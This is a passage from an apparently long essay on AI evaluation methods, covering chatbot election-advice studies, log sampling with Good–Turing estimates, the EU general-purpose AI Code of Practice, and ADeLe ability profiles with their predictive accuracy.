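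Other tests of election help gave different figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of the voting answers were incomplete or outdated. Counting incomplete answers is stricter than counting only wrong facts, which may explain much of the gap. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* in the Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write full guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't on the ballot.

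A chatbot can be good at looking up a deadline and bad at compiling a whole ballot, or the reverse. A regulator writing a rule for "election use" would have to decide which of these tasks it covered. The same problem will come up with "legal use", which includes both shortening the text of a lease and advising someone whether to plead guilty. Tests of narrower uses predict performance better, but someone has to write more of them.

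An evaluator can also score the effect on users instead of the answers. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes a British study of what people knew about politics after consulting a chatbot. About one in eight UK voters had turned to chatbots around the general election, and the study found little evidence that conversational AI makes people less informed. This is compatible with the American results, because someone can learn a lot about a party's policies from an answer that contains a mistake, while a wrong date can stop someone from voting.

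### Sampling from logged use

The nonprofit's researchers had to use search suggestions to estimate what people ask chatbots, but the companies that run the chatbots have logs of the actual questions. These companies can draw test cases at random from their logs, just as the depot's engineers picked parcels off the belt, without modeling the task environment in advance.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives an example of what a company can learn from its logs. Anthropic analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from one week. In the United States, about 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

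Even a log of this size contains few examples of a rare use. If all 250,000 conversations were American, about 1,275 were about elections and only 25 asked for a voting recommendation. Allowing only for random variation, the true share of such requests could be anywhere from about 0.006% to 0.014%. That is precise enough to show that they are rare, but 25 conversations are too few for a good test of how the system handles them. Evaluators would have to add their own cases, as in the stratified sample with extra torn labels.

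The office agent's operator could turn a log into a test by drawing 1,000 requests from last month, removing private details, and giving each request to the new version of the agent. Staff would then score the results. The hard part is recreating the conditions under which each request was made. A request to "move Thursday's meeting" makes sense only with the calendar as it was that day, so the operator needs copies of the calendar, mailbox and files from that time. The test must also run in a sealed copy of the company's systems so that the agent doesn't move real meetings.

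The rough wording of real requests is worth keeping, since it lowered every model's score in *RealSWE*. A log contains what the employee asked for and what the agent did, but it doesn't supply R, because the employee may have accepted a wrong answer without noticing.

### Estimating what the log has missed

A log can also give an estimate of how much future use will be of a kind that it doesn't contain. The method is called the *Good–Turing estimate*, after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, whom Good credited with the idea. It requires only two numbers. If n is the number of logged requests and N₁ is the number of task types that occur exactly once among them, then

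chance that the next request is of a new type ≈ N₁ / n

Suppose the office agent's log has 10,000 requests, and 400 request types occur in it exactly once. The next request then has about a 4% chance of being a type that isn't in the log, so the operator should expect about 40 such requests in the next 1,000.

Counting the types in a log helps estimate how likely the next request is to be of a type outside it. A logged request would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999 if its type occurs nowhere else in the log. This is true of 400 requests, or 4%. If use is stable, the next request is in the same position as any logged one, so the chance that its type is new is also about 4%.

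The algebra gives the same answer. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of all use, the expected number of types that occur exactly once is

E[N₁] = Σ n · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that a request is of a type that appears in none of n − 1 other requests. The operator does not need to know how many types exist or how common each one is.

The estimate's approximate 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂ − N₁²/n) / n, where N₂ is the number of types that occur exactly twice. With 150 such types in the log, the margin is about half a percentage point, so the chance of a new type is between roughly 3.5% and 4.5%.

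This method estimates the untested share, u. If the operator has tested the agent on every type in the log and it averages 95%, then u is about 4% and overall performance is between 91.2% and 95.2%, however the agent does on the new types. That range is 4 points wide, compared with 30 points when u was 30%. Testing every type is a lot of work, so suppose the operator skips the 400 that occurred only once. They make up 4% of the log, but a further step of the same method estimates their share of future use at 2N₂/n, or 3%, because it was partly luck that they appeared in the log at all. Adding this to the 4% for new types brings u to about 7%.

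### What the estimate assumes

Evaluators have to agree on what counts as a type. These invented figures show how the same 10,000 requests could give very different answers:

| How the operator sorts requests | Types that occur once | Estimated chance of a new type |
|---|---|---|
| By broad area ("writing") | 0 | 0% |
| By task ("shorten a contract") | 400 | 4% |
| By task and material ("shorten a German lease") | 2,600 | 26% |
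| By exact wording | 9,700 | 97% |

Every row is correct, but the useful one is the row in which a good result on one case of a type is a reason to expect a good result on another. If the types are broad areas, the farewell lunch is counted as "event planning" and the estimate of zero is falsely reassuring. If they are defined by exact wording, nearly every request counts as new, even though many differ only by a comma. An operator could get a low estimate by merging types, so a published estimate means little without the list of types.

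Sorting mistakes also change the estimate. If the program that labels the requests wrongly puts 100 of them into categories of their own, N₁ rises from 400 to as much as 500, and the estimate from 4% to as much as 5%. A program that forces every request into an existing category lowers the estimate and could hide the new tasks the operator is looking for.

The estimate also treats requests as independent draws from a stable pattern of use. They aren't independent if one employee tries the same unusual request twelve times in an afternoon. That type of request then counts as occurring twelve times, which makes the estimate too low. Counting each type once per employee per day would reduce the problem.

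The bigger assumption is that use stays stable, but an operator can check it. If an estimate based on September's log is that 4% of later requests will be of types not in the log, and the actual share in early October is 9%, use has shifted and the forecast is out of date.

### Objections to relying on logs

Logs exist only after release, so a developer deciding whether to release a new system has none to sample, and the system's first users become test subjects. For a new version of an existing product, the developer can use the old version's log. For a new product, the developer can start with a few hundred users and restrict what the agent may do without approval, much as Waymo entered each new city with few cars. Starting small works well when early failures are minor and someone notices them, but it doesn't help with a failure that would be unacceptable even once.

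Use can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. In the sample the company published in October, the share was 0.51%. The Good–Turing estimate would have given no warning of this roughly tenfold rise, because this type of conversation was already in the log.

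An overall average would hardly have changed. Suppose 14% of election conversations contain a wrong answer, and 5% of all others do. The overall error rate then rises only from about 5.0% to 5.5%, but the number of wrong election answers per 100,000 conversations rises from about 70 to 700, on the day when they do the most damage. This is a reason to test each use separately, and not to rely on last month's log when choosing which uses to test. In this case the change was predictable because the election date was known, and Anthropic wrote in October that it expected the share of election conversations to rise.

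Changes that follow from better systems are harder to anticipate. If last year's office agent was bad at spreadsheets, the staff will have stopped giving it spreadsheet tasks, and the log will contain few of them. If the new version is good at spreadsheets, the staff will send it hundreds once they find out, including some much harder than any in the old log. A log underrepresents the tasks at which the previous system failed, and those are often the tasks that a new version is supposed to add. Operators can sample again every week, but their samples will always be somewhat out of date.

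It may also be hard to tell from a request what work an agent will do. "Plan a farewell lunch" is one line in the log, but the agent might read the guests' emails, compare restaurants, pay a deposit and write to forty people. The agent chose those subtasks, and it may choose others next time. Operators can log actions as well as requests and apply the same methods to them, so that a payment to a new kind of recipient shows up as a new type. Single actions are fairly easy to list, but an agent with 20 kinds of action can combine them in about 10 trillion ways over ten steps, and a combination of harmless steps can cause harm. For example, an agent can harmlessly read a medical note and send an invitation, but copying the note into the invitation could harm the person it describes.

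### Dangers common to all uses

The most serious objection is that there are harms no user would test for. The law firm tests its agent on leases and the depot tests its own on invoices, but neither tests whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. A model that could do so would be dangerous in any product that let users reach that ability. If all testing were left to customers, thousands of them would each assume that someone else had checked.

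Wang and colleagues accept this. They allow rules for the technology itself as a last resort, under three conditions. Rules for uses must be demonstrably impractical for the risk in question. The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. And the rule's benefits must outweigh its harms. They compare this approach with nuclear safety, where regulators restrict materials without waiting for an accident. For biological weapons, they distinguish the danger that AI gives non-experts the knowledge they lack from the danger that it discovers deadlier pathogens.

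Even here, they want regulators to look beyond the model. Someone who plans a biological attack needs a design, then genetic material, a laboratory, and a way to grow, test and spread the pathogen. Each stage is a place to intervene, for example by screening orders for DNA. Whether this works depends on which obstacles AI removes. Controls on laboratory materials may remain effective if AI supplies only knowledge, but may be less effective if it finds a route that uses uncontrolled materials.

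### What the European Union asks of general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the models themselves and to reduce *systemic risks*, broadly those that could harm the public on a large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to identify a model's systemic risks, write scenarios of how each could come about, analyse the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. They must do this at least before the model goes on sale. If a risk isn't acceptable, they must add safeguards and assess it again.

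Some of these risks apply whatever the product is for. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. The first fits Wang and colleagues' conditions for a last resort well. Harmful manipulation fits less well because it depends heavily on who is talking to the model, for how long and about what. The same persuasive paragraph could come from a charity or a scammer.

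The code is meant to restore some of that context. It covers models, not the systems that companies build on them, but its signatories recognise that they should consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires evaluations to match both the abilities of likely misusers and the context in which the provider expects people to use the model. An evaluator who tests hacking ability with a bare chatbot, when criminals will connect the model to hacking tools, would not meet this requirement.

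Signatories also agree to keep checking models after release. They run lighter tests at set points in a model's life, monitor models on the market and take account of serious incidents. They review their whole framework at least once a year, including how they expect people to use their models over the next twelve months. This partly addresses the complaint that tests before release can't anticipate new uses.

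Another part of the answer is *open-ended testing*, in which testers explore a model's behaviour without a fixed list of questions. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, included it in a sample framework based on the code, as a way to discover unexpected behaviours and properties. Open-ended testing can find a problem that isn't in anybody's M. But testers choose what to explore as they go, rather than drawing a random sample, so their findings don't show how often problems occur. If they find ten strange behaviours in a month, the reason could be an unusually strange model or the testers' skill.

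The law still relies on the kind of technical threshold that Wang and colleagues criticise. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* said, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy, that they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold and consider measures of what models can do.

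The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can request access to a model for its own evaluations, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or ask the provider to withdraw the model. The rules for high-risk uses start in December 2027 at the earliest, so Europe is enforcing tests of general-purpose models before most of its tests of particular uses. Wang and colleagues recommend the reverse priority.

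## The case for measuring abilities instead of tasks

A law firm that tests an agent on leases and a developer that tests whether a model helps with pathogens both start with a known task. José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke, John Burden and their colleagues at Cambridge and Valencia want to predict how a system will do on tasks that nobody has named yet. They use the same scales to describe a system's abilities and how much of each ability a task requires. If this works, an evaluator can compare the two and estimate whether the system will succeed, even on a kind of task it has never tried.

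*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a high jumper. A coach who knows only that an athlete has cleared 85% of her jumps can't predict her next result without knowing how high the bars were. But knowing that she can clear two metres lets the coach predict that she will fail at three, even though she has never attempted it. The two-metre figure describes the athlete alone, while the 85% depends on both the athlete and the bars, just as average performance Φ depends on both the system and the task frequencies p.

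Ability scales are a step towards the "task theory" that Thórisson and colleagues called for, which would let researchers compare tasks by measurable properties. But the scales rely on judgements about what a question requires, while aircraft engineers can rely on physics.

### Difficulty and ability on one scale

Exam designers have long compared people and questions this way using item response theory, the method behind difficulty-driven sampling. It describes each question by its difficulty (b), its discrimination (a, how sharply it separates weak test-takers from strong ones) and the chance of guessing the right answer (c). Difficulty and ability are measured on the same scale, and when they are equal, the chance of success is halfway between c and 100%.

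If a question has four equally tempting options, c is 0.25. If its difficulty is 2 and a is 1, test-takers with abilities of 1 and 3 answer it correctly about 45% and 80% of the time. If a is 3 instead, the figures are about 29% and 96%, so the question separates the two much better. The simplest version of the theory, the Rasch model, sets a to 1 and c to 0, so the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty.

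Nobody has to know the abilities or difficulties beforehand, because a program finds the values that best fit a table of who answered which questions correctly. That works well for school exams but causes two problems for evaluators of AI. The difficulty of a question depends on who took the test, and the population of AI models changes completely every year or two. A new question also has no difficulty value until somebody has tried it, so the standard theory can't predict anything about an untested task.

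Psychologists have a partial answer to the second problem. In the *linear logistic test model*, from 1973, they list what each question requires and calculate its difficulty as a weighted sum of those requirements. They can therefore estimate the difficulty of a question that nobody has attempted. But the model gives each test-taker a single ability score, so it can't represent a system that is excellent at chemistry and poor at spatial puzzles.

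### Rating what a question requires

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to avoid both problems by rating the questions directly. Their method, which appeared in the journal *Nature*, is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It uses 18 scales:

| Group | What the scales cover |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | Attention; understanding text; expressing ideas; forming concepts; spotting relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one doesn't know; modelling other minds; logic; quantities; space |
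| Knowledge (5) | Natural, social, formal and applied sciences; everyday life |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the question is; how long a competent person would need |

Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels from 0, meaning the question doesn't require the ability at all, to "5+", with three example questions per level. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and doesn't see Anne move it to a box. A rater might give this puzzle level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantities. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

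The two scales in the last row cover ways a score can be misleading. A system may have memorised a familiar question, which makes its ability look higher than it is. If a page of ten easy sums counts as correct only when every answer is right, the system's ability looks lower than it is, because small chances of error add up.

Zhou and colleagues intend each level to indicate how many people can answer a question. At level *l*, a group of 10^*l* people should have a better than 95% chance of including at least one who can. Taken literally, this rule means that about a quarter of people can answer a level 1 question, 3% a level 2 question and 0.3% a level 3 question. The ratings don't follow it closely. One question, rated level 2 for mathematical knowledge, asks how long a picture of 4 by 6 centimetres becomes when it is enlarged to a width of 10. Surely far more than 3% of adults can work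 out that the answer is 15. It's safer to treat the levels as an ordered scale with worked examples.

Rating every question by hand would take too long, so the researchers gave the rubrics to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. It rated each of 16,108 questions on every scale, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is conventionally considered good. The five people's agreement with one another before the discussion averaged 0.83.

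### From scores to an ability profile

The 16,108 questions come from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. To measure a system's knowledge of natural science, an evaluator gives it all the questions and sorts them by the level of that knowledge they demand. The evaluator then drops every question that demands a higher level of any other ability, so that a physics question with very hard algebra doesn't count against the system's knowledge of physics. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this left 3,785 questions.

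The next step is to plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit a falling logistic curve. The system's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which for Llama was 4.3. Llama has an even chance of answering a question correctly at that level, a worse chance at level 5, and a better chance at level 3, though it can still get some of those easier questions wrong.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title as the *Nature* paper, use this case to show how ability differs from performance. Llama answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If an evaluator added 500 copies of the 699 questions at level 5, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. An ability score should therefore stay the same under a change in p that would greatly alter an average.

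The result won't hold under every change in the questions, though. Level 4 logic questions may also require level 4 mathematics in one collection but only level 1 in another, and the filter keeps both kinds. The researchers acknowledge that the result depends on which demands tend to occur together in their questions.

Repeating the procedure on every scale gives an *ability profile* of 18 numbers. The researchers did this for 15 models from three families. Larger models mainly had more knowledge than smaller ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were better at logic, working with quantities, spotting relevant information and modelling other minds. The finding about modelling other minds is shaky because it comes from only about 300 questions.

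Profiles can also explain test results that seem contradictory. OlymMATH is a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. One of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models solved 61.8% of the easy half and 13.3% of the hard half, so a commentator could use these results to argue either that such models reason or that they don't. The easy problems mostly require level 3 of logic and quantitative reasoning, while many more of the hard ones require level 4. The model's ability lies around these levels, where its success rate falls fastest. The profile roughly shows up to what level the model can reason, which is a better question than whether it can reason.

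### Predicting a single answer

Suppose a system has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and a question has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). Zhou and colleagues predict that the system will fail, because the question requires level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. Comparing averages would suggest that the system will succeed, since its average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25. The profile also shows that, to succeed, the system would need more of the second ability or the user would need an easier version of the question.

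To get a probability, an evaluator needs a rule for combining the abilities. One option in the paper's supplement is to subtract each demand from the matching ability, convert the difference x to a probability with the Rasch formula, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and average the results. In the example, the differences are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which give 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Prunty and colleagues use a different rule, which ignores abilities the question doesn't need and gives most weight to the weakest of the rest:

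z = α − log( (1/K) · Σ e^(−m) ), with a chance of success of 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here m is ability minus demand, K is the number of abilities the question needs, and α is a constant, set to 0 below. The choice of rule matters a great deal:

| Rule | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 67% |
| Geometric mean (fourth root of the product) | 52% |
| Prunty and colleagues' rule | 21% |
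| Weakest ability only | 12% |

The example seems clear because it relies on an unstated assumption close to the last rule. Some tasks do work that way. Someone with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive if they have never learned. In other tasks, a strength can make up for a weakness, as when a forgetful person keeps a good diary, so no single rule will suit both kinds of task.

Zhou and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a trained predictor called a *random forest*, which builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their answers. Each of the 15 models has its own predictor, trained on that model's past successes and failures. The predictor uses a question's 18 demand levels and guessing rating to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. The ability profile isn't an input, so good predictions are evidence that the demand ratings are useful,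 and only indirectly evidence for the ability scores.

Unlike a test average, such a predictor could rate each request to an office agent as it arrived and pass the doubtful ones to a person, so nobody would need to know p in advance. Evaluators would still need a scoring rule, R, because the predictor learns from questions with known answers, and the farewell lunch doesn't have one.

### How well the predictions held up

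The researchers tested the predictors on new questions under three conditions. In the easiest, the predictors had seen other questions from the same tasks. The next condition held out whole tasks, and the hardest held out whole benchmarks. The measure is AUROC, the same statistic as the sepsis alarm's AUC. Here it is the probability that a predictor gives a higher prediction to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5.

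The demand levels were compared with two alternatives that worked from the text of the question. One was a random forest using numerical summaries of the words, and the other was a small language model trained to predict success. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| New to the predictor | Demand levels | Trained language model | Word summaries |
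|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

These are the preprint's figures. The supplement to the *Nature* paper gives 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 for the demand levels, so almost nothing changed in between. (Two of its captions swap the last two conditions, but its other tables agree with the preprint.)

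On familiar tasks, the trained language model predicted as well as the random forest using demand levels, but it took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip once the questions had ratings. It also predicted better on unfamiliar tasks, which are the ones that matter for a general-purpose system, and its probabilities were better calibrated. On held-out benchmarks, its predicted and actual success rates differed by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

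An AUROC of 0.75 is still modest. Suppose an office agent gets 800 of 1,000 requests right and the company wants to catch 120 of the 200 failures before they do harm. If the predictions for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, staff would need to check about 220 requests at an AUROC of 0.84 and about 310 at 0.75. They would need to check 600 if they chose requests at random. So the predictor would save a lot of work even on unfamiliar tasks, but 80 failures would get through.

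The decline was steeper for reasoning models. The AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on held-out benchmarks, while for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of very hard questions and to gaps in the combinations of demands that the 63 tasks cover. They expect better coverage to bring results on new tasks up to the level of familiar ones, but they haven't tested this.

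All 15 models predate March 2025. Prediction on new benchmarks worked least well for the reasoning models, which are the most like current systems. o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly, and a stronger model would leave the predictor even fewer failures to learn from.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the paper for a wider audience, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will succeed on new tasks. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate for that model. The 88% may also be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88, rather than an accuracy on new ones.

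### Matching systems to jobs

In an August 2026 report, Prunty and colleagues applied the approach to newer systems and to real occupations. They wrote their own rubrics for 18 abilities, including several kinds of memory, and used them to rate 19,535 benchmark questions. They dropped two abilities and merged others that nearly always occurred together, leaving eight. They then profiled six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI.

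To find out what jobs require, researchers surveyed employees in six occupational domains, including warehouse work, programming and hospitality. After quality checks, 410 responses remained. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as problem solving or building rapport. For each chosen activity, they designed an imaginary "robot helper" by picking five abilities and dividing 100 points among them.

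The suitability score of a system for an activity is a weighted average, with the employees' points as weights:

log S = Σ w · c

Here w is an ability's share of the points and c is the system's level of that ability, on a logarithmic scale. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came first for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. Employees had given most of their points to the same few abilities for every activity, chiefly planning, language and memory. The survey therefore did not affect which system came first, though it changed the order lower down. GPT-4o mini, for instance, did relatively well at building rapport.

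The employees' weights show how important each ability is, but not how much of it the work requires. Suppose planning gets 60 points and language 40, and a system is at level 2 in planning and level 4 in language. Its score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4, or 2.8, whether the job is to plan a lunch for ten people or a conference for two thousand.

Prunty and colleagues describe the scores as comparative and say that the scores don't give the probability of success. A company can use them to decide which systems and activities to try first, but it still needs a pilot, just as an aptitude test can shortlist applicants without replacing their probation. The researchers would have preferred to rate the work itself on the rubrics, but that would have taken employees far too long, and few collections of real workplace tasks exist. The operator of an office agent could do this more easily by having a language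 model rate the requests in the agent's log.

### Are the abilities real?

An ability score is useful only if it measures a property that stays the same when the task changes. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) doubt that AI systems have such a property. Of three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence, they accept only *generality*, the aim of building systems that do well on many tasks. They reject *stability*, the belief that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and *realism*, the belief that performance comes from an underlying property of the system.

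Part of their evidence is that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, than on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is a good argument against a single quantity called intelligence, but a much weaker one against ability profiles, because two tests with different demands should rank models differently.

But their definition of realism also covers several hidden abilities. They imagine an engineer who designs a robot for handball, badminton and polo by giving it "athletic intelligence", expressed as a list of numbers. They argue that no such list can capture the conflicting requirements of the three sports. That is true if the sports have nothing in common, but a defender of abilities could list throwing, racket control and riding separately, and ask whether the same numbers help predict results in tennis. The thought experiment can't settle whether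 a short list is enough, so the question needs real experiments.

Dhar and colleagues would instead measure generality, as a system's expected performance over tasks drawn from a distribution Q. This is the formula for Φ with Q in place of p. They say that an evaluator only has to specify a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but nobody knows how to do that for an office agent. They also keep more of the ability approach than their conclusion suggests, because they still need a scale of task difficulty even though they don't measure abilities. They plot success against difficulty to distinguish between systems with the same average, using a curve from Hernández-Orallo's work.

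The best reply to them is a practical one. Engineers can use a number that predicts well without settling whether it corresponds to anything inside the machine. The supplement to the *Nature* paper makes it possible to check how much the 18 scales contribute, because Zhou and colleagues also trained predictors on other information:

| Inputs to the predictor | Familiar tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
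|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and guessing | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Five of the scales and guessing | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Abilities and knowledge only | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Unusualness, length and guessing only | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o's rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The ability and knowledge scales are clearly informative, since they predict success much better than unusualness, length and guessing alone. But on held-out benchmarks, the full set of scales beats a single rating of how hard the question looks by only about 0.05, roughly half its lead on familiar tasks. These results are good evidence that rating questions helps to predict success, though weaker evidence that AI systems have 18 separate abilities.

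Other teams have extracted one to three underlying factors from benchmark scores. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that it is inconsistent to accept so few factors and also describe the same models as "jagged", meaning very good at some things and oddly bad at others. The point is fair, but jaggedness doesn't show that ADELE's 18 scales match the models' actual strengths and weaknesses.

Prunty and colleagues found another reason for caution when they tested their method on 20 simulated systems with known abilities. The method recovered the shape of each profile well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. When each system had its own constant α, however, the correlation for the overall level was only 0.12, because adding 1 to every ability and subtracting 1 from α leaves all of the formula's predictions the same. When all systems shared one α, the correlation rose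 to 0.98.

The data can therefore show that a system is better at language than at planning. To say that it is better overall than another system, the researchers have to assume that α is the same for both. They also used the same formula to simulate the systems and to analyse them, so the simulation can't show that real systems follow that formula.

### Language models rating tests for language models

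It seems circular to evaluate language models using one language model's ratings of how demanding each question is. If GPT-4o rates questions too high when it has trouble answering them, the scale might measure little more than what is hard for GPT-4o.

Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater applies a rubric that people wrote and doesn't have to answer the question. Zhou and colleagues offer more direct evidence. GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict, as one would expect if it rated questions by its own weaknesses. But it was still the easiest to predict when DeepSeek-V3 replaced it as the rater, with an AUROC of 0.876 instead of about 0.88. The average over all models on held-out benchmarks fell only slightly, from 0.747 to 0.739. GPT-4o was also no more likely to fail the questions on which its ratings differed from the human consensus.

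That largely answers the objection that GPT-4o's quirks produced the results, but it doesn't rule out errors that all current language models share. Raters can also be badly wrong about individual questions. For example, GPT-4o rated a school biology question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for applied science. The human raters gave it 0, presumably because biology belongs on the natural science scale.

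Some abilities may be too vague to rate. Prunty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate every question, and dropped attention and "prospective memory" (remembering to do something later) because the two models' ratings hardly correlated. An office agent that has to send a reminder on Thursday needs both abilities. They checked the ratings for the remaining abilities by whether the two models agreed, but both models could be making the same mistake.

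### What the scales leave out

The ADeLe questions are all text. Very few involve navigation or require a system to act, see what happens and adjust, and most don't require it to model other minds. An agent that answers emails will use abilities that these questions barely test, and a predictor can't identify a weakness that none of its inputs describe.

The usual reply is that researchers can write more rubrics. Zhou and colleagues invite others to do so, including for a system's values and tendencies. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, calls this extension especially promising for safety. A system's tendencies are distinct from its abilities, so an agent that is able to ask before spending 400 euros may not do so.

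Both studies profile models rather than the products that companies deploy, which is another gap that new rubrics won't fix. Prunty and colleagues found that all six systems were weak at keeping track of things out of sight. A developer can make up for this with a small program that records where everything is. The finished agent would then have an ability that its model lacks, so someone would have to profile the agent with its tools. The scales also describe success on single questions, so a system's score won't show how quickly it learns a new task.

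### Too few hard questions

Both collections have few difficult questions. Zhou and colleagues say that theirs has very few good questions at level 5 or above. In Prunty and colleagues' collection, no question reaches level 5 on any of the eight merged abilities, and few reach level 4.

This affects the strongest systems most. Some abilities in the *Nature* study are above 5, which means the model still succeeded more than half the time at the highest level tested. To estimate such an ability, the researchers have to extend the model's curve beyond the data, which they do by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20. They give that assumed point half of the total weight in the fit, so an ability of 6 or 7 depends heavily on the assumption.

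Zhou and colleagues plan to add harder questions and a second rubric, running from 5 to 10+, for everything now rated 5+. They expect old scores to stay valid because weak models, whose curves are already near zero at those levels, would fail the new questions. That seems right for weak models, but the scores of the strongest models could change considerably, since real results would replace assumed ones. Someone would also have to write the examples for level 8 and judge which questions belong there, and by the paper's definition hardly anyone could answer those questions.

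## The case for testing systems on tasks that are new to them

An ability profile doesn't show how quickly a system would learn something it can't do yet. Bieger and colleagues want evaluators to measure this directly, by giving the system unfamiliar tasks and seeing how it adapts. Evaluators then don't have to guess that an employee will ask the office agent for a farewell lunch, as long as the test tasks are about as unfamiliar to the agent as the lunch will be.

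### Measuring how a system adapts

The basic measure is *learning rate*, how fast performance rises with training or how much training the system needs to reach a given score. Bieger and colleagues hope that an evaluator who knows a system's average learning rate over a class of tasks could predict how much training a new task in that class will take. Before averaging, the evaluator has to put the scores on one scale and correct for differences in task size and complexity.

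*Transfer* is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. Suppose the company that taught its office agent to assign invoices to budgets now wants it to assign staff expense claims too. It trains two copies of the agent on expense claims. One copy has already learned from 300 invoices. The figures are invented.

| | Claims only | Invoices first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on claims before training on any | 35% | 60% |
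| Claims needed to reach 90% | 400 | 150 |
| Invoices and claims needed in total | 400 | 450 |

The copy that learned invoices gets 60% of claims right before training on any, which Bieger and colleagues call *raw performance transfer*. That is 31 points below its 91% on invoices. Learning invoices first meant it needed 250 fewer claims, but counting the invoices, it needed 50 more examples than the copy that trained only on claims. A company that only wants help with claims should therefore skip the invoices, while a company that needs help with both benefits from the transfer. Transfer can also be negative. If train tickets on invoices belong to one budget and train tickets on claims to another, the habit the agent learned from invoices will cause mistakes.

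The evaluator measures *forgetting* by retesting the agent on the old task. If accuracy on invoices has dropped from 91% to 84%, learning the claims task lowered it by 7 points, which a test on claims alone would not have shown. The evaluator can also run the transfer tests on models with fixed weights by putting the examples in the request instead of training on them.

Bieger and colleagues also suggest plotting performance against the distance between the test task and the training tasks. An agent trained on English leases might do well on 95% of new English leases, 88% of Scottish ones and 70% of employment contracts. A gradual decline like this would be reassuring about how the agent would do on more distant tasks. But distance between tasks is hard to measure. An engineer can add measured amounts of blur to a photograph, but nobody knows whether organising a farewell lunch is further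 from working on a lease than making a spreadsheet is. Bieger and colleagues admit that measuring such distances requires a task theory that nobody has invented. Outside evaluators often don't know what a model was trained on either, so they can't be sure which tasks to measure the distance from.

A low score on tasks very different from the training tasks also needs interpreting. The agent may have produced nonsense, or it may have detected that the task was beyond its abilities and asked for help. Bieger and colleagues would count asking for help as a good way to fail.

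### Skill and what it cost to acquire

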